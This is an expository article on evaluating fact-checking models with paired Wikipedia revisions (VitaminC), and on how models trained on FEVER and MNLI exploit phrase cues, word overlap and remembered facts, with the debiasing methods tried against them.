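# Wikipedia Revision Pairs as a Test of Fact-Checking Models

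## What a fact-checking model is asked to do

A fact-checking model judges whether a piece of text supports a short factual statement. One way to test such a model uses edits to Wikipedia. In 2020, the English Wikipedia article on the coronavirus pandemic in Germany gave the country's count as 349 confirmed cases, until an editor changed 349 to 444. The older sentence refutes the statement that Germany has had more than 400 confirmed cases, and the newer one supports it, so a model must change its answer to judge both correctly. The example comes from *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), which introduced VitaminC, a large dataset of such cases.

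The example is easy for a person but gives a model very little to go on. The two sentences differ only in one number, and neither contains the figure 400. A model that only detects that the statement and the sentence are both about confirmed cases in Germany has no basis for answering differently for the second sentence. The model has to compare 400 with the number in the sentence.

### Claim, evidence and verdict

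Two texts go in. The claim is the short factual statement to check, and the evidence is the text against which the model checks it, here usually a single Wikipedia sentence. What comes out is a verdict: the evidence supports the claim, or refutes it, or does not contain enough information to settle the matter. In a notation close to that of Schuster and colleagues, the model is a function

f(c, s) ∈ {supports, refutes, not enough information}

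where c is the claim and s the evidence sentence. A claim that Germany had recorded 20 deaths would get "not enough information" on either version of the German sentence, since the sentence counts cases and recoveries and gives no figure for deaths.

Strictly speaking, a fact-checking model's verdict describes how a claim relates to a given text, not whether the claim is true. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) avoided the labels "true" and "false" in *FEVER* because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. The distinction matters in practice when the source can change. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title. The claim was correct until she won one in July 2019, and a model that checks it against her updated Wikipedia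 article should reverse its verdict. A model that relies on what it learned in training instead of the sentence it is given will keep returning the old verdict.

Finding the evidence is a separate task from judging the claim. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built for the purpose fetched the Wikipedia articles most similar to the claim, picked out the most similar sentences, and then judged the claim against them. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes the same three steps, document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification, as the usual approach. The evidence can be hard to find. To refute the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, a system may need a sentence that describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim does not mention Hawaii.

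Tests on Wikipedia revisions leave out the search for evidence. Schuster and colleagues assume a perfect retriever and give the model the right sentence. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, likewise supply "gold" evidence, which the dataset already pairs with the claim, so that any wrong verdict must come from the verification step and not from a bad search.

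### FEVER

Many early verification models were trained on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset that Thorne and colleagues released in 2018. It held 185,445 claims, compared with a few hundred in each of the datasets then in use for checking claims against evidence. Thorne and colleagues reached that size by having people invent the claims.

A team of 50 annotators did the work in two stages. In the writing stage, each annotator received a sentence chosen at random from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. The annotator also received a small "dictionary" containing the opening sentences of the pages that the sentence linked to, so that the claims would do more than paraphrase it. One annotator, given a sentence listing India's neighbours and the dictionary entry for China, wrote that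 India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

The annotators then altered their own claims in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
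| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

During trials, most annotators found it difficult to write a negation that did more than add "not". To discourage this, Thorne and colleagues gave them more examples and an interface that highlighted altered claims containing the word.

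In the labelling stage, an annotator who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, looked for evidence and chose a label. If the label was "supported" or "refuted", the annotator also recorded the sentences that justified it. About one claim in six needed more than one sentence as evidence. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

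The border between "refuted" and "not enough information" is partly a convention chosen by whoever made the dataset. FEVER's annotators were told that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person may hold two citizenships, so they were to answer "not enough information". Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, a later dataset that adds tables to the evidence, found that answer unnatural and told their annotators to label the same claim as refuted. There are also conventions for numbers. FEVER's annotators agreed that evidence of someone winning five Academy Awards supports a claim that they won three. By that rule, a claim of 349 German cases would still be supported after the edit to 444, though hardly anybody reads a case count that way.

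The training portion of FEVER contains 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted claims and 35,639 claims labelled "not enough information". The three labels are equally frequent in the development and test portions, so a blind guess is right a third of the time. Claims labelled "not enough information" come without any evidence sentence, since nobody found one, so anyone who trains a verifier on the data has to supply a substitute. Thorne and colleagues tried using a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia and, alternatively, a sentence from the page closest to the claim. The random sentences were mostly about something else, which makes the label easy to guess from the topic alone.

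### Natural language inference

Researchers had already studied the judging step at the end of the pipeline for years as natural language inference, or textual entailment. In this task, the model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The model does not search for evidence, because the premise is given.

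The main training set for this related task is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has about 433,000 sentence pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. MNLI takes its premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, whereas the older Stanford corpus, SNLI, took all of its premises from image captions. The training part of MNLI includes only five of the genres so that researchers can also test a model on genres it was not trained on.

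For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three sentences: one that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct (neutral), and one that was definitely incorrect. For a premise about 8 million in relief for emergency housing, the neutral sentence was that the 8 million dollars was still not enough to solve the problem. The amounts match, but you can't tell from the premise whether the money was enough.

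The two tasks are similar enough that researchers train one model on both. Schuster and colleagues treat the MNLI hypothesis as the claim and the premise as the evidence, with entailment standing for "supports", contradiction for "refutes" and neutral for "not enough information". People wrote both the MNLI hypotheses and the FEVER claims specifically for the datasets. MNLI writers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, whereas FEVER writers were given a type of alteration to make, and annotators labelled the claims later in a separate round.

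### Two kinds of model

Experiments on revision pairs use two kinds of model. The older kind is a comparatively small network that researchers fine-tune on labelled pairs. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained in two steps. In pre-training, the network processed about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The researchers selected 15 per cent of the word pieces at random and masked most of them, and the network learned to predict the originals of all the selected pieces. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the pre-trained weights using labelled examples of one task.

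For fact-checking, the claim and the evidence enter BERT as a single sequence with a separator between them, so that every word of one can influence how the network represents every word of the other. The network condenses the pair into one vector C, and a single added layer with weights W turns the vector into a probability for each verdict:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct verdict. In the smaller version of BERT, C has 768 entries, so three verdicts add 2,304 weights to the network's existing 110 million. The larger version has 340 million weights in total. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of weights in *ALBERT*, mainly by using the same ones in every layer. Its "base" size has 12 million weights and its "xlarge" size has 60 million. The main VitaminC experiments use these two sizes.

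Training rewards the network for giving the correct label, whether or not it compares the claim with the evidence. Because the pre-training text included Wikipedia, the network may already have some information about a fact before it receives any evidence.

The newer kind is the large language model, a much bigger network that continues a text and that people direct with written instructions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out the vocabulary for this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. A "zero-shot" prompt contains only an instruction, while a "few-shot" prompt adds some worked examples. Neither changes the model's weights. Schuster and colleagues gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 a prompt with six solved cases followed by the one to be judged. Each case gave an evidence sentence, then the claim, then the options "True, False, or Neither".

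A BERT-type classifier always returns one of its verdicts, but a prompted model writes text that may not contain a usable verdict. Aarnes and Setty require answers in a fixed format and exclude those that don't conform from their accuracy figures, so a reader of such figures also needs to know how many answers were excluded. In their main experiments, the model chooses between two verdicts, true and false, instead of three.

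By 2026 the two kinds had become less distinct. Aarnes and Setty fine-tune large language models from the openly available Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They freeze the original weights and train small matrices added alongside them. They compare these models with bigger ones that they only prompt, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

### What average accuracy can hide

Researchers usually test these models by setting aside part of a dataset before training, then reporting the share of correct verdicts the trained model gives on that part. This is a fair test for some purposes, but the held-out part comes from the same source as the training part, so any habits the writers had are present in both.

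Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) document such habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker who needed a contradiction wrote that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks", and the one who needed a neutral sentence added a purpose, to help provide for her family. Both sentences are reasonable, but when workers repeat these choices across a corpus, the word "not" comes to predict contradiction and purpose clauses come to predict neutrality, whatever the premise. Such a pattern is called a cue, a surface feature that predicts the right label in a dataset without showing that the claim is true. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the leading cues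 for contradiction.

Held-out accuracy cannot expose a model's reliance on a cue when the test data contain the same cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. A network could classify every such picture correctly by shape, as intended, or by position, and its accuracy on new pictures with the same arrangement would not show which rule it used. Moving the shapes revealed that the network had learned position. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) makes the corresponding point about language. If a dataset has systematic gaps, a simple rule can do well on test data that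 has the same gaps.

FEVER's data is split so that no Wikipedia page is the source of claims in more than one portion, which stops a model from benefiting from what it memorised about a particular page. The split does not remove the effect of the annotators' phrasing habits, because the same team wrote the claims in every portion. A model can exploit those habits from the claim alone, and Schuster, Shah and colleagues tested for this by withholding the evidence. A model can also count the words that claim and evidence share and answer "supports" when there are many, a mistake that Aarnes and Setty consider easy to make with numbers. If a test set contained only the newer German sentence, with its 444 cases, a model that answered "supports" because both texts mention confirmed cases in Germany would get the same score as a model that had compared 444 with 400.

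## How a model can score well without checking the evidence

A model that does not compare the claim with the evidence can still use the phrasing of the claim, the number of words the two texts share, and facts it learned in pre-training. It can use all three on a single test item, so researchers have tried to remove them one at a time.

### Phrases in the claim

In 2018, two groups measured phrase cues in natural language inference using classifiers that saw the hypothesis but not the premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained such a classifier on each of ten datasets. On SNLI it was right 69 per cent of the time, about twice the 34 per cent baseline from always giving the most common label. On four other datasets it did no better than this baseline, so the cues are a flaw in particular datasets rather than in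 the task itself.

The other group asked how much the leak helps models that do see the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues called a test item "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. ESIM, a strong network of the time, scored 85.8 per cent on SNLI overall, 92.6 on the easy items and 71.3 on the hard ones. Deleting the easy items from the training data would not solve the problem. If you remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral sentences and becomes a cue for those labels instead.

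Schuster, Shah and colleagues brought the method to fact-checking in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. They trained a claim-only BERT on FEVER, and it scored 61.7 per cent on the development set, where always giving the same answer scores 33.3. NSMN, the leading FEVER system at the time, scored only eight points higher with the evidence, at 69.7 per cent. An older model that also read the evidence scored 52.1. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports nearly the same claim-only score, 61.5 per cent, for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, but 88.9 per cent when the model could read the evidence. Better models evidently make more use of the evidence, though the claims alone still reveal as much about the answer as before.

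To find the phrases responsible, Schuster, Shah and colleagues ranked every two-word phrase in the training claims by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase and l is a label. The term p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that fall in claims with that label, and p(l) is the label's share overall. When the phrase carries no information about the label, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The factor p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are this phrase in a claim with this label. It keeps rare phrases from topping the list. A phrase that occurs only once, in a refuted claim, has a p(l | w) of 1 for that label but is no use to a model.

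The top phrase for "refutes" is "did not". In training, 83 per cent of its occurrences were in refuted claims, although only 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims, or 20.5 per cent, are refuted. If p(l) is approximately 0.205, the ratio is 0.83 / 0.205, or about 4.05, and its natural logarithm is 1.40. The published score of 0.001478 then implies a p(w, l) of about 0.00106, so roughly one phrase in every 950 in the training claims is a "did not" in a refuted claim. "Yet to" predicts the same label more reliably, at 90 per cent, but is rarer and scores about half as much.

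Most of the other phrases near the top are also negations, such as "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to". FEVER's annotators were discouraged from just adding "not", and they seem to have relied on a few substitutes that then became cues too. Supported claims also have cues. For example, claims containing "at least one" were labelled "supports" 90 per cent of the time.

The cues carry over to the development set, where 90 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. Phrase cues could help with about a third of the supported claims there, a third of the refuted ones and a sixth of the rest, by the same paper's estimate. Other ways of collecting claims leave fewer cues. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which gathered claims through a game, found no phrases that gave the label away in both its training and development data.

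### Phrasing or knowledge?

A claim-only BERT might also do well because it was pretrained on Wikipedia. The claim "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935" contains no suspicious phrase, but the playwright's birth date is in BERT's pretraining text.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues tested this explanation with InferSent, an older network that does not go through BERT's pre-training. They trained two claim-only versions. One started from GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. These are learned from a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts have similar numbers, and they carry some information about the world. The other version started from random numbers and could learn only from the FEVER claims and their labels. It scored 54.1 per cent, against 57.3 with GloVe. The GloVe version beat a constant answer by 24 points, and the version without outside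 knowledge beat it by nearly 21.

The control shows that a model can score well above the baseline from phrasing alone. It is weaker evidence about BERT, which scored another 4.4 points higher, since some of that gain may have come from memorized facts.

### The Symmetric Test Set

Schuster, Shah and colleagues next built a test in which phrases in the claim could not help. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence about a contrary fact, so that the new pair had the same label as the old one. Crossing the two pairs gives two more, with the opposite label:

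| | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | He played for the Giants and no other team. |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | refutes (original pair) | supports |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | supports | refutes (new pair) |

Every claim and every evidence sentence now occurs once with each label. Among these four pairs, "did not" goes with "refutes" exactly half the time, and a model that sees only the claim can do no better than guessing. The full Symmetric Test Set has 956 pairs, built from 99 supported and 140 refuted originals. Two people checked 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94 per cent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88.

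Three models trained on FEVER did badly on the newly generated pairs. The table gives their percentage accuracy, excluding "not enough information", and the results of a remedy described below.

| Model | FEVER development set | Generated pairs | FEVER, reweighted | Generated pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

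Mislabelled pairs cannot account for falls of 23 to 28 points when the checkers disagreed with only 6 per cent of the labels. Schuster, Shah and colleagues drew the originals from pairs that NSMN had judged correctly, which rules out that it failed because the subjects were too hard. But this selection may have enlarged the fall. If NSMN relied on phrases, the pairs it got right would contain more than the usual share of claims whose phrasing matched their label, and that phrasing would mislead it when new evidence reversed the label. The labels are also exactly balanced only when all four pairs count, so 50 per cent is a rough reference point for scores that leave the originals out.

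Many of the invented sentences are false. In one, Telemundo is an English-language network, and in another, Tim Roth is an American actor. A model that relied on remembered facts would do badly on these sentences, as would a model that relied on phrases, so the score does not distinguish the two.

### Reweighting the training data

The remedy in the same paper leaves the model alone and changes how much each training example counts. Example i gets a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is zero or more. For a phrase w and a label c, the bias is then

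b(w, c) = (total weight of claims with w and label c) / (total weight of claims with w)

An optimiser chooses the α values, before any training of the model, to minimise

Σ_w max_c b(w, c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first part is smallest when no label dominates any phrase. The second part keeps the added weights from growing too large, and λ sets its strength. Training then multiplies each example's loss by its weight. Suppose "did not" were the only phrase of interest and occurred in 100 claims, 83 of them refuted. To bring the refuted share down to a third, each of the other 17 claims would have to count almost ten times as much as a refuted one. The actual weights, which had to suit all phrases at once, lowered the refuted share for "did not" from 83 to 35 per cent.

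Reweighting raised accuracy on the generated pairs by a little over three points for both ESIM and BERT, but lowered accuracy on FEVER by 4.8 points for ESIM and 1.6 for BERT. Some loss is expected, because the cues that reweighting suppresses help models score well on the FEVER development set. But BERT's loss may have been due to chance. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) give averages over five training runs in the paper's code repository. In those averages, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs from 57.5 to 61.6 per cent, while its accuracy on FEVER stayed at about 86 per cent.

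Either way, most of the gap remained. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) did better by training the main model alongside a claim-only model and multiplying their predicted probabilities, so that the main model gains little from learning patterns the claim-only model already captures. This added 9.8 points on the symmetric set. According to the comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the method reached 66.3 per cent on that set and lost 1.5 points on FEVER. The 66.3 per cent is still far below the mid-80s that the same kind of model scores on ordinary FEVER data.

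### Phrase cues in large language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found that prompted models make use of the habits of FEVER and MNLI annotators even without training on those datasets for the task at hand. They had two language models write new inference items from recent Wikipedia text, some in the style of MNLI and some with instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. Eight other large language models then judged the items, first intact and then with words missing.

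The design depends on which words carry the cues. Deleting the nouns destroys much of the content but leaves "not" and "never" in place. Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes the negations. The measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives,

R = 100 · (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c)

where s is accuracy and c is chance. Without nouns, the models kept 50 to 75 per cent on the MNLI-style items and 37 to 57 per cent on the cue-free ones, and every model kept more on the MNLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models that took this test. That is the pattern to expect if small function words were giving labels away.

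One volunteer labelled most of the items, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction was the same for all the models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that the eight models scored 93 to 98 per cent on the intact cue-free items. So these models can exploit a phrase when it is present, but they don't depend on it as the claim-only classifiers did.

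### Word overlap

A claim-only classifier cannot show whether a model relies on word overlap, because overlap involves both texts. The standard test for such reliance is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI treat a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up of its words. That rule would mean that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors". They also tested two narrower versions of the rule. One accepts any consecutive words from the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other accepts any complete grammatical unit, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

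MNLI's training data favors such a rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the broadest version of the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those correctly by adding one rule about negation, without using word order.

HANS has 30,000 examples made from templates. The overlap rules give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always correct on the first half but mostly scored below 10 per cent on the second, where guessing would give 50. BERT, which scored 84 per cent on MNLI, got none of the examples right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Crowd workers averaged only 76 per cent, but they did about equally well on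 both halves.

The problem seems to come more from the training data than from the networks. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, most of the models did very well on HANS. They did so partly by learning the templates. When the researchers left passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses out of the added data, BERT got none of them right in testing, probably because all the passives in that data were non-entailments.

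The effect is easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores 84.6 per cent on MNLI but 9.5 per cent on the HANS examples where overall word overlap misleads. New datasets can contain the same cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, tests a rule that labels the pairs with the most overlap "entailment", those in the middle "contradiction" and those with the least "neutral". The rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57 per cent on the unfiltered data and 40 per cent on the harder of the two final sets.

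The evidence is less direct for large language models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) argues that they tend to answer "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share much of their wording, because that answer was usually correct in their training data. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to perform worse when the two shared less wording. That is only a correlation, and inferences between differently worded sentences may be harder.

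In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal representations of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that reuses most of its words but changes the meaning. A model passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third. Models built to measure similarity passed almost every time when the change was to a named entity, but struggled when it was to a colour, a size or a spatial relation. A changed case count seems more like these changes than like a changed name. However, Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between representations, and a model might still recover the difference by the time it gives a verdict.

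Models can also use word frequency as a shortcut. General verbs occur more often than specific ones, so a premise with "whisper" is likely to entail a hypothesis with "talk". In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) separated test items that follow this pattern from items that go against it. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 74.0 on the first group and 61.7 on the second, where chance is 50. Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap from 12 points to 23, and nearly all of the improvement was on items where the shortcut works.

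### Remembered facts

Remembered facts contributed little to the scores of small networks trained on FEVER, but they may be the main reason large language models lose so little accuracy when the evidence is hidden. *ContextClaim* (2026) reports that GPT-4o classified FEVER claims as supported or refuted with 88.7 per cent accuracy from the claim alone. Adding a summary of retrieved Wikipedia text raised this by 0.6 points. RoBERTa, trained on FEVER claims for this two-way choice, had reached 79.1 per cent without evidence.

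GPT-4o's score shows that it seldom needs evidence on FEVER. The score does not prove that the model ignores evidence when it has some, or show how much of its performance came from memory and how much from phrasing. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses both simple word-count classifiers and prompted language models as claim-only baselines. Comparing them helps separate memory from phrasing, because a word-count classifier has no pre-training to draw on.

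Talman and Chatzikyriakidis make such a comparison for BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages that answer them. A word-based classifier that saw only the yes/no questions got 64.5 per cent, slightly less than always giving the more common answer, so the phrasing did not help. Yet five large language models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance without the passages. On MNLI, where the cues are in the phrasing, the same models kept 26 to 51 per cent without the premise. The most likely explanation is that the models used biomedical knowledge. They are less likely to have memorised the test questions, since on a related set they performed about as well on questions published after their training data as on older ones.

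How accurately a model can judge a claim from memory depends on the fact. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares one prompting method with and without retrieved text, using Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini. On statements about cities, the model scored 96 out of 100 without retrieval and 95 with it. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, it scored 63 without retrieval and 78 with it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also found that models performed above chance on three fact-checking datasets when given only the claim. Providing the correct evidence added up to 20 percentage points on FEVEROUS.

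Models sometimes do not label a claim true or false when they have no evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims from memory, and it answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them. By FEVER's definitions, that would be the right answer for all of them, since the model had no text to judge by.

Gradually removing the evidence is another way to test whether a model relies on memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) does this and compares the model's internal state with its state when it is told to use general knowledge. An ordinary model drifted towards the general-knowledge state as evidence was removed. A model trained to resist this drift stayed stable on three of four datasets. On the fourth, Climate-FEVER, both models stayed closer to the general-knowledge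 state, possibly because its evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources. Tests on Wikipedia revisions also use isolated sentences as evidence, usually one at a time.

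## How an edit to Wikipedia becomes a pair of test items

For the Symmetric Test Set, people had to invent a contrary fact for each of the 239 original pairs. Wikipedia's editors write contrary sentences every day when they correct a mistake or update a figure, and Schuster and colleagues built most of VitaminC from those edits. Most edits change only the wording or layout, so much of the work went into finding the minority that change a fact.

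### From 200 million revisions to 107,056

Schuster and colleagues started with the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles as of January 2020. They added the articles that those pages refer to, about 100 for each, and every article in FEVER. For each article they downloaded up to 500 of the most recent revisions. In May 2020 they added all the articles related to COVID-19, with another 41,000 revisions, which brought the total to about 200 million revisions. From each revision they extracted the changed sentences and stored the versions before and after the edit.

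No team could read all of this, and new edits arrive at more than 6,000 an hour, according to BigDATAwire (2021). Schuster and colleagues therefore used a BERT classifier to make the first selection, after training it on a small set of edits that people had already labelled. They then sent human annotators the sentences it rated most likely to contain a factual change, about 305,000 in total, or one or two for every thousand revisions.

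The labelled edits came from *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (Yang, Halfaker and colleagues, 2017), which sets out 13 reasons for making an edit, drawn up with Wikipedia editors. Four students used the list to label 4,977 revisions chosen at random from the first half of 2016. The most common reason, at 33 per cent, was "wikification", which means adding links or formatting text to fit the style guide. Only 5.5 per cent of the revisions were "fact updates", such as new numbers, dates or scores. Another 12 per cent were "elaborations", which added new content.

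The annotators for VitaminC read 304,671 edited sentences and accepted 107,056 of them, or 35 per cent, as factual. Fact updates and elaborations together make up about half that share of Yang and colleagues' random sample, so the filter seems to have saved the annotators a good deal of reading. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues labelled whole revisions rather than single sentences, and allowed several reasons for each.

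The test for a factual revision is whether one could write a claim that the edit affects. If s₁ is the old sentence, s₂ the new one and v(c, s) the correct verdict on claim c given sentence s, the revision is factual when some claim exists for which

v(c, s₁) ≠ v(c, s₂)

One editor replaced "stringent" with "drastic" and "seriousness" with "severity" in a sentence about quarantines in China. This edit is cosmetic because it doesn't change the verdict on any claim. Another cosmetic edit moved the number of COVID-19 deaths in front of the number of recoveries. An edit to a sentence about spaying does qualify, because it changes the verdict on the claim that spayed animals tend to gain weight. The old version presents this claim as true, and the new one presents it as a superstition.

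### Two claims for each edit

Next, 70 native English speakers wrote and reviewed the claims. For each factual revision, they were to write one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and a second claim with the verdicts reversed. They delivered their work in weekly batches, and Schuster and colleagues checked random samples and asked for corrections.

One of the published examples concerns the Prius, Toyota's hybrid car. The old sentence puts Prius sales at 4.7 million units and 66.8 per cent of the company's total. The edit changed these figures to 5.264 million and 65.4 per cent. With the claims slightly shortened, the four combinations are:

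| | Before: 4.7 million, 66.8% | After: 5.264 million, 65.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Prius sold less than 5 million units, over 65.5% of the total. | supports | refutes |
| Prius sold more than 5 million units, less than 65.5% of the total. | refutes | supports |

The old sentence supports both parts of the first claim, because 4.7 is less than 5 and 66.8 is more than 65.5. The new sentence contradicts both parts, because 5.264 is more than 5 and 65.4 is less than 65.5. The second claim reverses both comparisons. As in the Magic Johnson example, each claim and each sentence appears once with each verdict.

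The example is a little easier than it looks. Both figures cross their limits in the same edit, so a model can get all four verdicts right by comparing only the sales figures, without recognizing that 65.4 is just below 65.5. The new sentence also gives a higher running total for July 2014 than the old one gives for September 2014, so at least one version must be wrong. The test items are still valid because the verdict depends only on the sentence supplied.

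### Why the claims avoid exact values

Annotators had instructions to avoid copying exact phrases and values where possible when writing claims. Suppose the first Prius claim had been "Prius sold 4.7 million units, representing 66.8% of TMC worldwide sales" (TMC is Toyota Motor Corporation). Ten of its 11 words occur in the old sentence, which supports it, but only eight occur in the new one, which refutes it. A model could choose the right verdict by counting shared words.

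The same eight of the published claim's 14 words occur in both the old sentence and the new one. The limits of 5 million and 65.5 per cent occur in neither. Counting shared words therefore gives the same result for both sentences, so the model has to compare the numbers.

A claim that asserts a limit in this way, and not an exact value, is a bounded claim. For a figure that an edit raises from x₁ to x₂, the annotator can write "more than z" for any z such that

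x₁ ≤ z < x₂

The old sentence then refutes the claim and the new one supports it. In the German example, z is 400, which lies between the old figure of 349 and the new figure of 444. If the claim uses "less than z" instead, the old sentence supports it and the new one refutes it, provided z is strictly between the two figures.

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) measured how many of the words in FEVER claims also occur in the evidence. The share was 69 per cent for supported claims, 59 per cent for refuted ones and 54 per cent for those labelled "not enough information". The ten-point difference between supported and refuted claims is enough to make overlap a useful cue to the label. The same paper describes VitaminC as having lower overlap between claim and evidence. But the rule about copying applied only "when possible", so some claims will still share an exact value with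 one of the two sentences.

### What the real revisions yielded

Not every edit allows two opposed claims. When an editor only added a fact, or removed one without replacing it, the annotators wrote a single claim. The version that lacks the fact then usually gets the verdict "not enough information". Adding up the published counts for the training, development and test portions gives these totals:

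| | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real revisions | 163,272 | 93,161 | 69,291 | 325,724 |
| Synthetic revisions | 81,590 | 81,590 | 0 | 163,180 |
| Total | 244,862 | 174,751 | 69,291 | 488,904 |

In half of the real pairs, the sentence supports the claim, as one would expect if each claim fits exactly one version of its sentence. In the other half, the sentence contradicts the claim 57 per cent of the time and neither supports nor contradicts it the other 43 per cent. If every claim occurs with both versions, there are 162,862 claims, or about one and a half for each factual revision.

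As in FEVER, each article contributes to only one of the three portions. Schuster and colleagues kept FEVER's assignment for articles in both datasets and assigned the rest at random.

Annotators agreed on the verdicts with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, slightly above FEVER's 0.68. The figures come from different samples, with claims produced in different ways, so the small difference means little. Still, the similar scores suggest that bounded claims and near-identical sentences did not make labelling much harder for people.

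### Synthetic revisions

The second row of the table comes from invented edits. Real Wikipedia edits mostly concern facts that change often or that people get wrong. An actor's past honours seldom change, but a model should still respond to the evidence when it checks a claim about them. Schuster and colleagues use the example of a claim that Tom Hanks was honoured by a president. A model should accept the claim when the evidence supports it and reject it when a fictional sentence contradicts it.

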